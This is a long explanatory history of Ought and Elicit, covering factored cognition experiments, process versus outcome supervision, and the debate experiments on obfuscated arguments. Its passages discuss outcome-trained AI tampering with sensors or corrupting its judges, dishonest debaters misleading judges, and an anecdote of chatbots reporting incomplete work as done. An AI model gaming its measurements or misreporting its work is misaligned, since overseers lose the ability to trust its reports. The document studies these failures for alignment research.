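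Ought also built Ergo, an open-source Python library for combining statistical models with human judgments, and later dropped it. In an online Q&A in August 2022, Ought explained that the bottleneck for many forecasts was the research and reasoning behind them rather than the forecasting software. Jungwon Byun, who joined Ought as chief operating officer in 2019 and is now regarded as a co-founder of Elicit, gave the same account in a 2024 Latent Space podcast interview, *Supervise the Process of AI Research*. She said the team had been helping people express beliefs as probabilities, for example about a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, but realised after a few months that people mostly needed help finding things out.

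### From forecasts to scientific papers

Ought had considered building a tool for literature reviews before it chose forecasting, but expected many others to build one. GPT-3, a language model OpenAI released in 2020, was general enough to make a research assistant seem possible, and Ought spent a few months working out what such an assistant should do. It embedded staff with researchers and tried features for finding experts and for asking good research questions. Elicit's web page had almost no information about the product, but people had to explain why they were signing up, and most wanted help reviewing literature.

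According to Byun, the team then aimed to launch a feature every week and double the number of users every month. Stuhlmüller wrote the first version in a weekend. Users could enter a question, such as how the supplement creatine affects cognition, and get a list of claims from papers. Often neither the claims nor the papers were relevant, and the team put printed examples of bad results on the wall as an incentive to improve.

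In April 2022, about 1,500 people a month were using Elicit. By August it had about 10,000 monthly users, who reported saving one or two hours a week. Unlike the contractors who had judged film reviews, these users brought their own questions and cared about the answers. But they were using Elicit to get their work done, so their satisfaction was much weaker evidence about whether splitting tasks into parts had helped than a controlled comparison would have been.

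### Why the human experiments ended

Ought announced that it had finished the factored evaluation experiments at the end of 2019, but gave no reason. Ought and its founders later explained why they built a product. They did not explain why they could not have continued the experiments alongside it.

In August 2022, Ought named three advantages of building a product. The first was access to users who cared about good reasoning and had hard problems, which Ought needed because its research depended on reasoning steps that people endorse. The second was faster feedback for the team. The third was that Elicit could show a safer way to build AI in practice, which Ought hoped other developers would adopt because it was useful to them, whether or not they cared about safety.

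The founders gave Latent Space a more personal account. Stuhlmüller had tried a start-up before Ought, decided it was too early, and founded a nonprofit to do research until the technology was ready. Byun called them both "product people at heart". They wanted a more direct effect than publishing research, which helps people only after someone else turns it into a product. This account makes the change look like the next stage of an old plan, but both founders were running a company by then and had reason to remember it that way.

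Other explanations fit the dates less well, or have less direct support:

- **Better language models.** GPT-3 came out in 2020, after the experiments had ended, so it cannot have prompted the decision. It could explain why Ought did not go back to human participants. Stuhlmüller said that Ought could have run the same experiments with models if suitable ones had existed in 2017.
- **Brittle results.** Ought's accuracy of 0.69 on two-layer trees was a poor basis for building deeper ones. But Ought presented the low accuracy as something to fix, and continued to build on factored cognition afterwards.
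- **The size of the trees.** A tree large enough to be interesting needed hundreds or thousands of judgments. Ought wrote in 2020 that "human work is too expensive", though it was explaining why good reasoning could become abundant only through automation. The same would have been true of deeper experiments.

The cost of human work was probably the most important of these problems. If judgments had been cheap, Ought could have tried many more trees and rules for combining judgments, and the other two problems would have mattered less. This is an inference from the numbers in Ought's reports, not an explanation that Ought gave.

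### One question split among many model calls

In the literature tool, language models took over the roles that Ought had designed for people. One of Ought's examples was the question "Was this a double-blind study?" A study is double-blind if neither the participants nor the researchers know who is getting the real treatment. In the tree below, the first question and the one about a placebo come from Ought, and the rest are invented.

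- Was this a double-blind study?
  - Did the participants know which treatment they were getting?
    - Does this paragraph state that there was a placebo?
    - Does this paragraph state that the placebo looked like the drug?
  - Did the researchers know who was getting which treatment?
    - Does this paragraph state who could see the list of assignments?

A model answers each of the lowest questions for one paragraph at a time. It returns a confidence level and the phrases it relied on, so a person can check them. With three questions, a paper of 60 paragraphs takes 180 calls to the model. That is almost as many as there were assignments in Ought's two-month tree from 2019, but a computer can run the calls at the same time.

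Using models also made it much easier to isolate the steps, because a model call contains only what the program puts into it. However, if a paper was in the model's training data, the model may answer based on that training.

Splitting a paper into paragraphs causes the same problem as the 200-character quotations did. A paper might mention identical capsules in one paragraph and explain 20 paragraphs later that the doctors could tell them apart by the label. Each paragraph alone gives a misleading answer, so the call that combines the answers has to detect the conflict.

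This tree also differs from those in Mosaic because Ought's developers could design it once and use it for every paper, whereas Mosaic's participants had to work out for themselves how to divide each question. A fixed tree is closer to ordinary crowdsourcing, and it avoids the part of the factored cognition hypothesis that was hardest to test. Ought did try dividing questions case by case in early 2021 with a feature called composite tasks, in which GPT-3 suggested research questions and users could have it split each of them further. Byun told Latent Space that the feature didn't work and that people found it overwhelming. Elicit instead grew around a sequence of steps Ought had chosen in advance: search, extract and summarise.

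### The Interactive Composition Explorer

In autumn 2022, Ought (2022) released the software it had been using to develop such programs, the Interactive Composition Explorer (ICE). A developer writes a *recipe*, a short Python program that describes how to split a task, and ICE runs it and displays every call as a tree in a browser. Someone who gets a wrong answer about blinding can open the tree and look for the paragraph where the mistake started. Ought's *Factored Cognition Primer*, a tutorial released alongside ICE, teaches readers to write recipes.

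According to the library's page on PyPI, the main catalogue of Python software, people, models or both can carry out the same recipe in *Interactive Composition Explorer*. This would have helped Ought's earlier experiments, because a researcher could have given the same steps to contractors and to a model and seen where their answers differed, without building a separate app for each.

Ought also learned from ICE about checking a model's reasoning. In *Radically Better Reasoning*, a 2026 interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Byun said that reading through a model's steps in order is an inefficient way to find mistakes and does not scale. By then she preferred checks that span multiple steps, such as changing an input to see how much the conclusion moves, or looking for claims that contradict each other. The judges of the claim trees could not have made such checks, because each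 of them saw only one step.

### The case for supervising the process

In April 2022, Ought published *The spectrum*, its main argument for building Elicit this way. It distinguishes two ways of training a system. With *outcome supervision*, developers adjust the whole system to get better final results. With *process supervision*, they choose and check each step based on whether there is good reason to think it does its job.

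A system can have separate parts without being process-based. MuZero, a program that learned to play Go, chess and shogi at expert level, has one network that appears to predict what will happen next in the game. But its developers trained all its networks together to win, so the numbers passed between them need not correspond to anything a person would recognise as a board position.

Ought compares three ways to build a system that answers questions:

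- An outcome-based system is a single network that learns to go straight from questions to answers.
- A process-based system has separate networks for writing search queries, picking out relevant passages and shortening the answer. Each learns from human examples or feedback on its own task.
- A system in between has the same parts, but learns to write whatever search queries lead to highly rated answers. Ought put OpenAI's WebGPT in this group.

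If users give high ratings to confident answers, the third system could learn to search for one-sided sources, even though nobody asked for that. In the second system, a person judges whether a query is a sensible way to look for evidence before anyone knows what answer it leads to.

Ought gave two main reasons to prefer process supervision. First, many important questions, such as the effects of a policy over 30 years, have no outcomes to train on. People trust some things without having seen results from very similar cases. Engineers, for example, expected the James Webb Space Telescope to unfold correctly because they understood its parts and the plan. Second, a system trained on outcomes has an incentive to make the measurements look good, whether or not things *are* good. A capable enough system might tamper with the sensors or corrupt the institutions that judge it. This incentive disappears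 if nobody trains the system on the final measurement.

The argument depends on a large assumption, which Ought stated openly, that long tasks can be broken into short ones that make sense independently (factored cognition). Ought ran the human experiments to find out how far this is possible, but they ended without an answer. If it is possible only for routine work, process supervision can be used for literature searches but not for the policy questions that Ought cared about most.

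Ought also conceded that outcome supervision is very tempting, because a developer can improve almost any well-designed process's score on some overall measure by training all its parts together. The parts then gradually lose their separate meanings. This had already happened in computer vision and language processing, where structured systems had fallen far behind.

Ought sketched how a process-based system might resist pressure to improve its overall score by becoming harder to understand. If one component proposed adjusting some of the system's internal numbers only because this improved the score, another would reject the proposal because it would make the parts harder to understand. Ought noted that this protects only a single system and requires a fairly clear distinction between parts that have their own role and parts that don't. It also doesn't stop a competitor from accepting the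 better score. Ought hoped that norms, laws or good results from process supervision would reduce that pressure.

Others took up the argument under the name "process-based supervision". According to *Thoughts on process based supervision*, a commentary on the Alignment Forum, Holden Karnofsky cited Ought's version in an essay on how to align very capable AI, but said he got the idea mainly from Christiano.

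### Objections and replies

In late 2021, a supporter of Ought's earlier work asked in an online discussion how Elicit related to AI alignment. Donors and researchers had endorsed Ought as a test of Christiano's ideas, but it was now building a research tool. Ought answered that Elicit continued the test. It argued that training a system on human-understandable subtasks might be safer than training it as a whole, but that developers would use this approach only if it worked about as well. Elicit would show whether it did. Ought also expected better research tools to help people working on AI policy and safety.

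The first half of this reply describes a real experiment, but Elicit's popularity is not evidence of how that experiment turned out, because researchers may choose Elicit for its search engine or its tables. Testing whether splitting tasks keeps up with using a single model would require comparing the two on the same questions and papers, and repeating the comparison as models improve.

Another questioner worried that the submodels might be misaligned or might be dangerous in combination. Ought replied that smaller models with narrow tasks have less room for hidden knowledge, and that people can more easily check whether they work as intended. Ought did not expect to avoid end-to-end training altogether, but thought that any reduction would help.

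The other main objection was that a good research assistant also speeds up research on making AI more capable. Ought accepted that Elicit would do this to some extent, but argued that if Elicit were useful enough to have a large effect, it would also be very useful for safety research and would encourage developers to adopt a safer design. It therefore expected the overall risk to fall.

That conclusion does not follow from usefulness alone. If many more people work on capabilities than on safety, a tool that helps each of them equally adds more to capabilities work than to safety work. Ought seems to have recognized this, because it planned to focus on safety researchers and admitted that it was not yet serving them very well. In April 2022 it also pointed out that, as a nonprofit, it had no obligation to make a commercially successful product. This remained true of Elicit for another 17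 months.

### The spin-off

In September 2023, Elicit became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that is also legally committed to a public purpose. Ought sold it the intellectual property, and most of the staff moved there. Christiano, Owain Evans and Owen Cotton-Barratt, three board members without a stake in the new company, made the decision. They had an independent valuation and advice from nonprofit lawyers. Evans had led the ThinkAgain study and written about the claim trees.

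The board reasoned that a company could raise money and grow, which would serve Ought's mission better, and that Ought would receive shares in it on terms the board considered good. Elicit raised $9 million in its first round of venture funding and reported more than 200,000 users a month. By April 2024, four months after launching a paid version, it had annual revenue of about $1 million, although some of the investors the founders approached had doubted that researchers could pay and had suggested a legal assistant instead.

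In October 2023, Elicit described its main contributions to AI safety much as Ought had, as improving reasoning in society and developing process supervision. But Elicit now had investors who expected a return, so it was no longer free of commercial obligations.

### Longer texts and fewer pieces

Early versions of Elicit had to split a paper into pieces, find the right one and answer from that. By 2024 language models had improved enough to read a whole paper at once, so some of the splitting was no longer necessary. Byun told Latent Space that this had shifted the team's attention from breaking down tasks to breaking down the evaluation of those tasks. Ought had made the same shift with its human experts in 2019. In 2024 a model filled the expert's role, and the remaining problem was to show users which sentences supported its answers.

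Some steps also worked better with more context. When Elicit searches for papers, it first selects around 400 candidates and then ranks them. It used to score each paper separately. Stuhlmüller considered it "a lot more powerful" to give a model the whole list, because a paper's value depends on what else is available, and users don't want ten nearly identical papers at the top. The word "best" in the SAT questions had likewise made it necessary to compare the options.

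Stuhlmüller still saw an advantage in separate steps. When a system goes from 200 million papers to an answer in stages and the answer is wrong, the developers can find out which stage failed. If a single model reads everything and a new version suddenly does worse, they have little information about why.

### Elicit and Ought in 2026

Elicit is now a company that sells research software, with a growing business in drug development. It raised another $22 million in February 2025 at a valuation of $100 million, when it had more than 400,000 users a month. According to The Cognitive Revolution, seven of the 20 largest life sciences companies were customers by mid-2026. They use it, for instance, to rank possible drug targets or justify a drug's price to regulators and insurers.

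The main product in 2026 is the Research Agent, which plans and carries out an investigation by itself. *Introducing Routines* (Annamalai, 2026) describes how users can also have it repeat an investigation every week, for example to add new findings on a cancer therapy to an existing summary each Monday.

The agent still works by decomposition. It writes a plan in a small programming language that Elicit's engineers designed. A plan might screen a set of papers and then extract the dose from those that pass. Ordinary software carries out the plan and calls a model for each paper. This guarantees that every paper gets the same treatment, even among thousands, although the model may still misread some of them.

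Stuhlmüller illustrated the value of this with an informal test. He and his colleagues asked Claude, ChatGPT and Elicit to analyse about 100 papers on the toxicity of a type of cancer drug, then asked how many they had analysed. The general-purpose models responded that they had not done all 100. He blamed this on training that rewards a convincing final report. Although this is an anecdote from a competitor, it shows the failure that process supervision is meant to prevent, since the report looked fine and the problem emerged only when the team asked about the process.

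The agent is closer to the original hypothesis than the Elicit of 2021 was in that it decides how to divide the work, but it is further away in other ways. A subtask may now cover a whole paper or be a job for another agent, which is much more than ten minutes of human work. The models that do these jobs come from large AI developers, who train them mostly on outcomes. Elicit still trains some models itself, but mainly to save money and time. The links between steps are explicit, but the steps themselves are much larger and harder to inspect than Ought wanted in 2022.

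Stuhlmüller has also become less certain. He joked that he and his colleagues had been "young and naive" when they put so much weight on process, though he thought their reasons had largely held up. He thought it was still an open question whether it is better to check the process or the result. He considered it feasible to check many properties of a company's strategy, such as whether its claims are consistent, but a "much rougher prospect" to break the whole strategy down into verifiable parts.

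One current project at Elicit addresses a problem that came up with the film reviews, where weak evidence only means something when combined. When a friend had cancer, Stuhlmüller used Elicit to find relevant studies and still had about 5,000 after filtering, which he thought were too many for a model to reason about well at once. Elicit is therefore trying to have models build an explicit summary of what is known, perhaps as a diagram of causes or a spreadsheet, and revise it with each new paper. People could inspect the summary, but keeping its parts consistent is still an unsolved research problem.

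The evidence on how well Elicit works is mixed, and much of it comes from the company. In May 2026, Elicit reported results on 994 reviews from Cochrane, an organisation known for careful summaries of medical evidence. Elicit's search found 95% of the relevant studies, and it scored 97% on screening abstracts, 99% on screening full texts and 96% on extracting data. If each figure is the share of relevant material that survives that step, and the errors are independent, about 88% survives all four (0.95 × 0.97 × 0.99 × 0.96).

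AI Search Evidence Wiki, an independent collection of studies on such tools, gives a more cautious assessment. In comparisons with completed reviews, a larger share of Elicit's results was relevant than in the original searches, but Elicit missed more of the relevant studies. Its results also varied when researchers repeated a search. The accuracy of the data it extracted depended on the field, and the wiki recommends checking that data. Some of these studies may have tested older versions of Elicit.

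To evaluate its Research Agent, Elicit built a test of advice on drug development that scores the reasoning as well as the answer. The agent covered 76.7% of the considerations rated important in the test, compared with 68.8% for Claude Opus 5 Max. This lead is modest and comes from Elicit's own test, and mentioning the right considerations does not always lead to the right decision.

Ought still exists formally but has been largely inactive since the spin-off. The spin-off is also the latest entry in Ought's *Updates*. In 2023 the board expected minimal operations for the next few years and said Ought might resume its activities if Elicit returned profits to its investors.

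## The dispute over what the experiments showed (2020 to 2022)

A reader of Evans's summary of the claim-tree study wrote that the results did not seem very conclusive and that Ought did not seem to have published further updates. The reader asked what this implied for alignment schemes that depend on factored cognition. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher who had worked at several start-ups, answered harshly in August 2022 that people are bad at splitting up problems, that anyone who has worked at a company of more than a dozen people knows this, and that the result of Ought's relay was predictable.

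Wentworth labelled his post a rant. He deliberately argued only one side so that others could challenge the intuitions behind it, and warned that his considered opinions were usually kinder. He also thought it was great that Ought had tested the idea at all, and he believed that making it work would be extremely valuable.

### Companies as evidence

Wentworth called HCH "The Infinite Bureaucracy". He argued that having people who are all trying to help would not set HCH apart, because most real bureaucrats are trying to help too. He thought large organisations fail mainly because good *interfaces* are scarce. These are places to divide a problem so that the people working on each part need to know little about the other. Assembly lines have good interfaces, but people rarely find new ones, and anyone who could do so reliably would make a lot of money. Factored cognition would have to split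 almost every subproblem of alignment, and Wentworth thought that failing to split even one could ruin the result.

One commenter objected that groups regularly achieve things that individuals cannot. The commenter said that basically all the start-ups backed by the investor Y Combinator that sold or went public for over $100 million had more than 100 employees. Wentworth replied that success leads companies to hire, and that Instagram had about 13 employees when Facebook bought it for $1 billion. He added that 100 people have 100 times as many hours as one person, but one of them may still do most of the thinking. Factored cognition requires a group to succeed when nobody does more than a small part of the thinking.

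Companies are imperfect evidence because they pay for labour and so avoid wasteful ways of dividing it, while the factored cognition hypothesis allows such waste. Another commenter guessed, from a handful of mostly software projects, that a team's speed grows with the square root of its size. A team of 100 would then work ten times as fast as one person, with each member producing a tenth as much per hour. That would be poor value for an employer but more than enough for iterated amplification, which only needs a team to do somewhat better than one member. However, the people on those projects could talk to each other freely.

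### Overlapping knowledge

Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, argued from his experience as an engineer that this talking is essential. He agreed that ten people can design a better and more complex device than any one of them could, but only if they constantly explain things to each other, until each understands much of what the others are doing. If 100 people each spent a tenth of the time instead, he expected the project to fail, because nobody would understand the task well enough to do it.

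At his last job, Byrnes often worked on a single project's algorithms, laser and chip specifications, and user requirements. He was not the best person for each of these tasks, but the best solution to a laser problem is sometimes a different algorithm, which someone who knows only about the laser won't think of.

In an earlier discussion, Byrnes had compared factored cognition to presenting a report at a meeting and then leaving, so that you aren't there to object when someone suggests an idea you tried last week without success. The writer he was answering, who was working on a series of posts about factored cognition, agreed that this was a problem but thought it might be solvable. The writer also noted that people often can't split a topic well until they have thought about it a lot.

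Ought's film-review study had a similar weakness, because the second expert had read the whole review but could reply only with quotations. Ought proposed letting that expert object in words, which would be like letting Byrnes's speaker stay for the rest of the meeting. This would also require a person or model who knows the whole text.

### Two predictions about the relay

A participant in the relay told Wentworth that players spent most of their turns catching up and repeating each other's work. Eventually one person, usually the same one, would ignore the notes and solve the whole problem in a single turn. This account matches only some of the published results, although Wentworth thought it basically matched them. The players who solved Prize Strings did so in three turns by building on each other's work.

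Wentworth also recalled that in the summer of 2019 Christiano told him about HCH and an upcoming Ought experiment. He immediately asked what the fallback plan was for when the experiments failed, and Christiano answered that it was to go back to more foundational research. The relay had ended more than six months earlier, so Wentworth was predicting the failure of either a different experiment or one that was already over, though he may not have known the relay's results.

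Rohin Shah, by contrast, wrote down a prediction before anyone had played. He predicted that a relay would take more than 50 times as long as one person to solve Shlegeris's example, the puzzle about cube numbers. Shlegeris expected to solve it alone in about five hours, so the relay would take more than 250 hours, or 1,500 ten-minute turns. Shah's intuition was that the players would never finish unless one of them could solve the puzzle within a single turn, though he admitted that he was probably not imagining the clever strategies they might develop.

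Shah thought a 45-minute problem was much more doable. He suggested that the fifth player might ignore the first four, work out the answer and explain the method for later players to program. Wentworth's participant described something similar.

The relay results cannot confirm the figure of 50. The players worked for 48 hours in total, less than a fifth of the time Shah expected the cube puzzle alone to need. Even a 45-minute puzzle would need 225 ten-minute turns if it took 50 times as long, and the longest chain had 41. The results do fit his more general expectation that explaining unfinished work to a stranger in ten minutes is very hard.

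### Copies of one model

Shah had expected the relay to go badly, but he was more hopeful about factored cognition than Wentworth was. He thought a group of AI copies would differ from a human bureaucracy in three important ways: the copies would share the same aims, they could use much more sophisticated protocols, and there could be far more of them.

**Shared aims.** Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long written about alignment, had also raised this point, arguing that in economists' models of firms and markets, most inefficiency comes from people having different interests. If everyone wanted the same thing, it would be puzzling why large hierarchical firms exist. Wentworth had read some of the same research and concluded that a major difficulty is working out who or what contributed to a result. He thought this would remain hard even among people with a common goal, and he had seen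 plenty of coordination problems in start-ups of about 20 people who mostly shared one.

A third commenter supported Wentworth with an example from a shared house during the pandemic. The housemates spent hours each week negotiating what they were allowed to do, until they agreed that anyone could do anything if they paid the house $1 for each one-in-a-million chance of catching covid. Everyone trusted the others to report their risks honestly, but the price still saved a great deal of negotiation because each person knew from it what their choices cost the others.

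Wei Dai accepted that sharing such information takes work, but asked why that should make HCH fail when its tree has unlimited labour. He too was sceptical of HCH, and objected mainly to Wentworth's confidence.

Ought's experiments offer some support for Wentworth. Participants in Mosaic and the relay were very slow even though they had little reason to work against each other, so conflicting interests can't be the main explanation. But the participants' labour was scarce, so the experiments don't answer Wei Dai's question.

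A protocol here is an agreed way of splitting problems and handing over work. An organisation has to teach it to every employee, whereas developers can train one model to follow it and then copy the model. If learning a good protocol took 20 hours, teaching it to all 103 relay players would have taken 2,060 hours, while the players spent an average of 28 minutes each on the puzzles. Shah thought, without much confidence, that they could have done significantly better by designing a protocol in advance.

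Wentworth accepted this argument. But he said that if protocols are what would make HCH work better than existing institutions, they should be central to the proposals, and testing them on people should be a high priority. He credited Ought with roughly this kind of work and knew of nobody else doing it.

Detailed protocols also have a disadvantage. Ought researcher William Saunders had earlier argued that HCH would be safer if a team of experts wrote a manual on how to split questions and trained workers to follow it. A reader objected that this gives up part of HCH's original appeal, because people had hoped that ordinary human reasoning would catch unexpected problems, and the experts would now have to foresee the important ones. Saunders partly agreed, but noted that a person following a manual can still recognise a typo or a confused question.

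If each copy can ask two subquestions, then after 100 rounds of amplification the model approximates a tree of $2^{100}$ (about $10^{30}$) copies. Shah expected the approximation to be fairly bad, but thought such a large group could use strategies that no human organisation can. Wentworth replied that bureaucracies seem to get worse as they grow, and that one could defend almost any idea by supposing that things change at very large scales.

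Shah agreed that size is a reason for optimism only if larger groups do at least slightly better than smaller ones. He imagined that a group of copies of himself would do much better than he would alone, provided they had time to develop a protocol. Wentworth expected a small team of copies of himself to do far better than he would, but thought the team would end up not using very many copies. They therefore disagreed mainly about whether groups keep improving as they grow.

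Ought's closest evidence on this comes from comparing one-layer and two-layer arguments about film reviews, but the difference in accuracy was too small to support either side.

### Persuasive mistakes

Wentworth also described how larger trees could become less reliable. Someone far down the tree might ignore their question and instead argue that the person at the top urgently needs to know something else. If the argument is gripping, the next person may pass it up whether or not it is correct. At each level, people drop dull messages and pass on compelling ones, so the person at the top receives the messages that people are most likely to repeat. This can happen even if everyone is honest and trying to help.

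A simple model shows when this becomes dangerous. Suppose each person asks $b$ subquestions and the tree has $d$ levels below the top, so there are $b^d$ people at the bottom. A fraction $r$ of them write a persuasive but wrong message, and each person above passes such a message on with probability $q$. The expected number that reach the top is

$$r\,(bq)^d.$$

If each person asks ten subquestions, one person in a million writes a bad message, and readers pass on half of the bad messages they see, then on average about 0.003 bad messages reach the top with five levels and about ten with ten levels. The number shrinks with depth only if $q$, the share of bad messages that readers pass on, is below $1/b$, where $b$ is the number of subquestions per person. These readers would therefore have to stop more than 90% of bad messages at every level.

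Shah agreed that this could turn out to be a major problem, but saw no strong real-world evidence that it alone would make teams useless. Another commenter suggested letting people in the tree run experiments to check claims against the world, which Wentworth said would make him much more optimistic. He expected copies of himself to watch out for such messages, but he distrusted this intuition. Most people, he reasoned, probably think a society of copies of themselves would work better than the real one, and most are probably wrong.

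Others pointed out that HCH could spend over 99% of its effort on checking, with many teams criticising each other's work. Wentworth replied that this only moves the difficulty, because a person who can't tell a real expert from a convincing fraud also can't tell which of the people offering to check the experts are competent.

The film-review study roughly indicates how often people accept misleading arguments. With the 25th percentile and a threshold of 50%, about a third of the false claims passed, far more than the 10% that would keep mistakes from multiplying in the example above. The rate may be lower for accidental mistakes, since experts wrote the study's misleading arguments to persuade. But it may be higher for messages that have already passed several levels of selection, which no one in the study saw.

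### What a failure with people can prove

In a separate exchange, someone asked Shah whether iterated amplification might work even if nobody could ever demonstrate it by having people with little time solve, for example, the hardest exercise in a textbook they had not read. Shah thought it might. He didn't expect a small number of people to solve such exercises without additional tricks, and he doubted that Ought did, since it had talked from early on about automating or reusing steps to make larger trees possible.

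According to Shah, Ought looked for tests where success would help build a case for safety, not tests where failure would show that factored cognition can't work. The use of oracles in Ought's *Progress update* (2018) fits this account, because the oracles answered the least informative subquestions and left the doubtful ones to ordinary participants.

The table illustrates this asymmetry with made-up numbers for someone who starts out 50% sure of the factored cognition hypothesis and updates on the result of one test.

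| Test | Chance of success if the hypothesis is true | Chance of success if it is false | Belief after success | Belief after failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardest textbook exercise | 5% | 0.1% | 98% | 49% |
| Easy puzzle | 90% | 50% | 64% | 17% |
| Easy puzzle, but the set-up works only a third of the time | 30% | 17% | 64% | 46% |

A small group would probably fail the hardest exercise even if the hypothesis were true, so failing it is almost no evidence against the hypothesis. Failure at an easy puzzle is strong evidence against it, unless the software, the instructions or the participants' inexperience could also explain the result.

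Ought's tests were closer to the easy puzzle than to textbook exercises. One person can answer an SAT reading question in 5 to 10 minutes, and the relay puzzles did not take much longer. Shah's argument is therefore a weaker defence of the hypothesis than it would be if Ought had used textbook exercises. The stronger defence is that the experimental set-ups may have been at fault.

Ought itself described this difficulty in its *AMA*, a public question-and-answer session held within days of Wentworth's post. It said that choosing the right task had felt about as hard as choosing the right way to split it. When an experiment failed, the staff could not easily tell whether they should have simplified the task further or whether splitting it did not work. The findings seemed "brittle" and depended heavily on assumptions about the task. Ought called Wentworth's post an interesting perspective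 but did not answer its arguments in the session.

The results mostly support Wentworth on time, error rates and skill. Easy reading questions took many times longer to answer when they were split up, judges often disagreed about single steps of short arguments, and even willing, capable people did not quickly learn to divide a problem well. Anyone planning to rely on small groups of untrained people has to take these results into account.

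The results are much less informative about the systems Shah had in mind. If each workspace held one judgment and asked two subquestions, the film-review study's 2,722 judgments would fill only 11 levels of a tree, while Shah's example had about 100. Ought also did not test a fixed protocol with people who had practised it for weeks. That would have been affordable with a small team, and Shah's hopes and Wentworth's reply to them made it an obvious next experiment.

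Wentworth did not think the field needed to wait for experimental evidence, because he thought everyday economic life provides far more evidence than any experiment, at far lower cost. One commenter thought people could trade real-world examples for and against factorization forever, and asked instead how researchers should update on each other's results and what preregistration would look like in alignment research. Wentworth liked one proposed experiment, *sandwiching*, in which non-experts and a model together try to match an expert, though he expected it to go badly too.

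## Later tests with people and with language models (2020 to 2026)

By the time Wentworth and Shah were arguing about Ought's results, groups at OpenAI and New York University had tested related questions with human judges. They used debates instead of trees of isolated workers, so one judge usually followed a whole exchange. But the judge still knew much less than the debaters, so the results are relevant to one of Ought's open questions, whether a checker with limited context can still judge correctly. Evidence on the other question, whether splitting a task further makes the answer more accurate, came mostly from language models.

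### Physics debates at OpenAI

In the second half of 2019, a team at OpenAI led by Elizabeth Barnes ran debates between people. Two debaters who understood a physics problem defended different answers, one of them honestly, and a judge who did not understand the problem had to pick the right answer. Stuhlmüller had hoped to work up to this kind of gap between expert and judge eventually. Most questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that require careful thinking about concepts but little calculation. In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues set the demanding target that judges should choose correctly more than 90% of the time after reading for at most ten minutes.

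Free-form debates did not work reliably, even with very capable judges who spent about an hour on them. The dishonest debater ignored questions, pretended to misunderstand them and steered the discussion away from weak points. The team therefore made the debaters pick one disputed claim at a time, and the last, narrowest dispute decided the whole debate.

That exposed a problem with ambiguity. Each argument could be at most 250 characters long, which was too short to define terms. In a debate about an iceberg with an air bubble inside, the dishonest debater could use "the iceberg" to mean the ice and air together when defending one step, and the ice alone when defending the next. No single meaning made both steps true. Barnes and colleagues expected this problem whenever someone takes a small piece of an argument out of context.

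Their remedy, cross-examination, lets the honest debater question a copy of the opponent from earlier in the debate. The copy is isolated from what came later, so it doesn't know which step is now under attack and can't choose the most convenient definition. Human debaters can't be copied, so they could instead go back and replay the debate when an answer differed from what the other side expected. The team found the method promising in several examples.

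### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

In 2020 the team ran into a problem that its debate rules could not fix, which Barnes and Christiano call the *obfuscated argument* in *Debate update*. Both debaters know that an argument's conclusion is false, but neither knows where the mistake is. The honest debater can only reply that each step has a small chance of being wrong.

Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. Fast tests prove that it has prime factors without revealing them. A dishonest debater can deny this by picking a number X and claiming that there is no prime factor below X and none above it. At least one of these claims is false, but an honest debater who could always tell which could find the factors by trying different values of X. In the prime-counting example from 2018, Bob could always identify which half was wrong because in theory he had unlimited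 computing power.

A judge might recognize the RSA argument as dishonest because it looks so different from an honest one. The physics arguments were harder to dismiss, and as far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, a dishonest debater could build one for every question they studied. The debater argues for a subclaim that is probably true if the answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if the answer is wrong. After many repetitions of this step, a false answer rests on several false subclaims that all sound reasonable.

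Honest arguments can look just as long and fragile. Two of the team's honest arguments had around 30 steps each, with less than half of the tree written out. At the ends of the branches, the debaters disagreed by at most about four percentage points (100% against 96%). The judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a step to side with the honest debater, which is far more precise than Ought's film-review judges had been.

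Checking a few steps at random doesn't help much either. If one step in 1,000 is wrong, examining ten of them in a debate gives a 1% chance of finding the mistake. Checking all of them may be impossible. According to *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, the version of a computation that a person can judge may be too long for an AI system to write out, although the system's own version is short.

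Barnes and Christiano concluded that people can trust an argument only if it is small enough for them to search for a single flaw, or robust enough to hold up despite a few flaws. They believed that such arguments could not justify many important decisions, and that this problem might limit iterated amplification too. They thought machine-learning experiments or theory would probably do more to solve it than further experiments with people.

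*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025), the main theoretical reply so far, changes who has to find the flaw. A prover, Alice, splits the problem into subclaims, and an estimator, Bob, only assigns each a probability. Alice must then pick a subclaim and state whether Bob's probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that subclaim. If neither can locate a flaw, Bob wins. In the RSA example, Bob could give both claims 50%, and Alice could not show which probability was wrong.

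Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest Bob can win on average against a dishonest Alice using not much more computation than Alice. An honest Alice can win only if she finds a *stable* way to split the problem, meaning that small changes in the subclaims' probabilities do not greatly change the conclusion. A July 2026 revision corrected an error in an earlier version's definition of stability.

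This condition excludes many arguments that Ought hoped to check with deep trees. Suppose a conclusion is true only if 100 independent steps are all true. If each step is 99.9% likely, the conclusion is 90% likely, but if each is 99% likely, the conclusion is only 37% likely. Few human judges can tell 99% from 99.9%, so the method rejects such an argument even when it is sound. It favours arguments with some redundancy, like a program with many overlapping tests.

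### Judges who see only part of a story

The group at New York University used reading questions, as Ought had in 2018 and 2019, but with stories of about 5,000 words. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), 14 writers each argued for assigned answers, some right and some wrong, in up to 500 characters, and chose one to three supporting quotations. Then 194 online workers had 90 seconds to choose between two answers, and could open the story but had no time to read it all. Some saw only the story, some also saw the quotations, and some also saw both the quotations and the arguments. The workers did best with the quotations and no arguments.

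The writers had not replied to each other's arguments, and a debate may need such replies. A follow-up by Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), added counter-arguments, hired better judges and gave them five minutes per judgment. The 16 judges were the top half of a pilot group. When they saw only quotations, they were right 74.8% of the time and wrong 17.5%, and abstained on the rest. When they also saw the arguments and counter-arguments, they were right 72.2% of the time and wrong 20.7%, a difference that could be due to chance.

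This weakens the case for Ought's proposal to let the second expert object in words, since the counter-arguments were roughly that kind of objection. But these judges could search the story themselves, so they needed an expert's explanation less than Ought's judges did.

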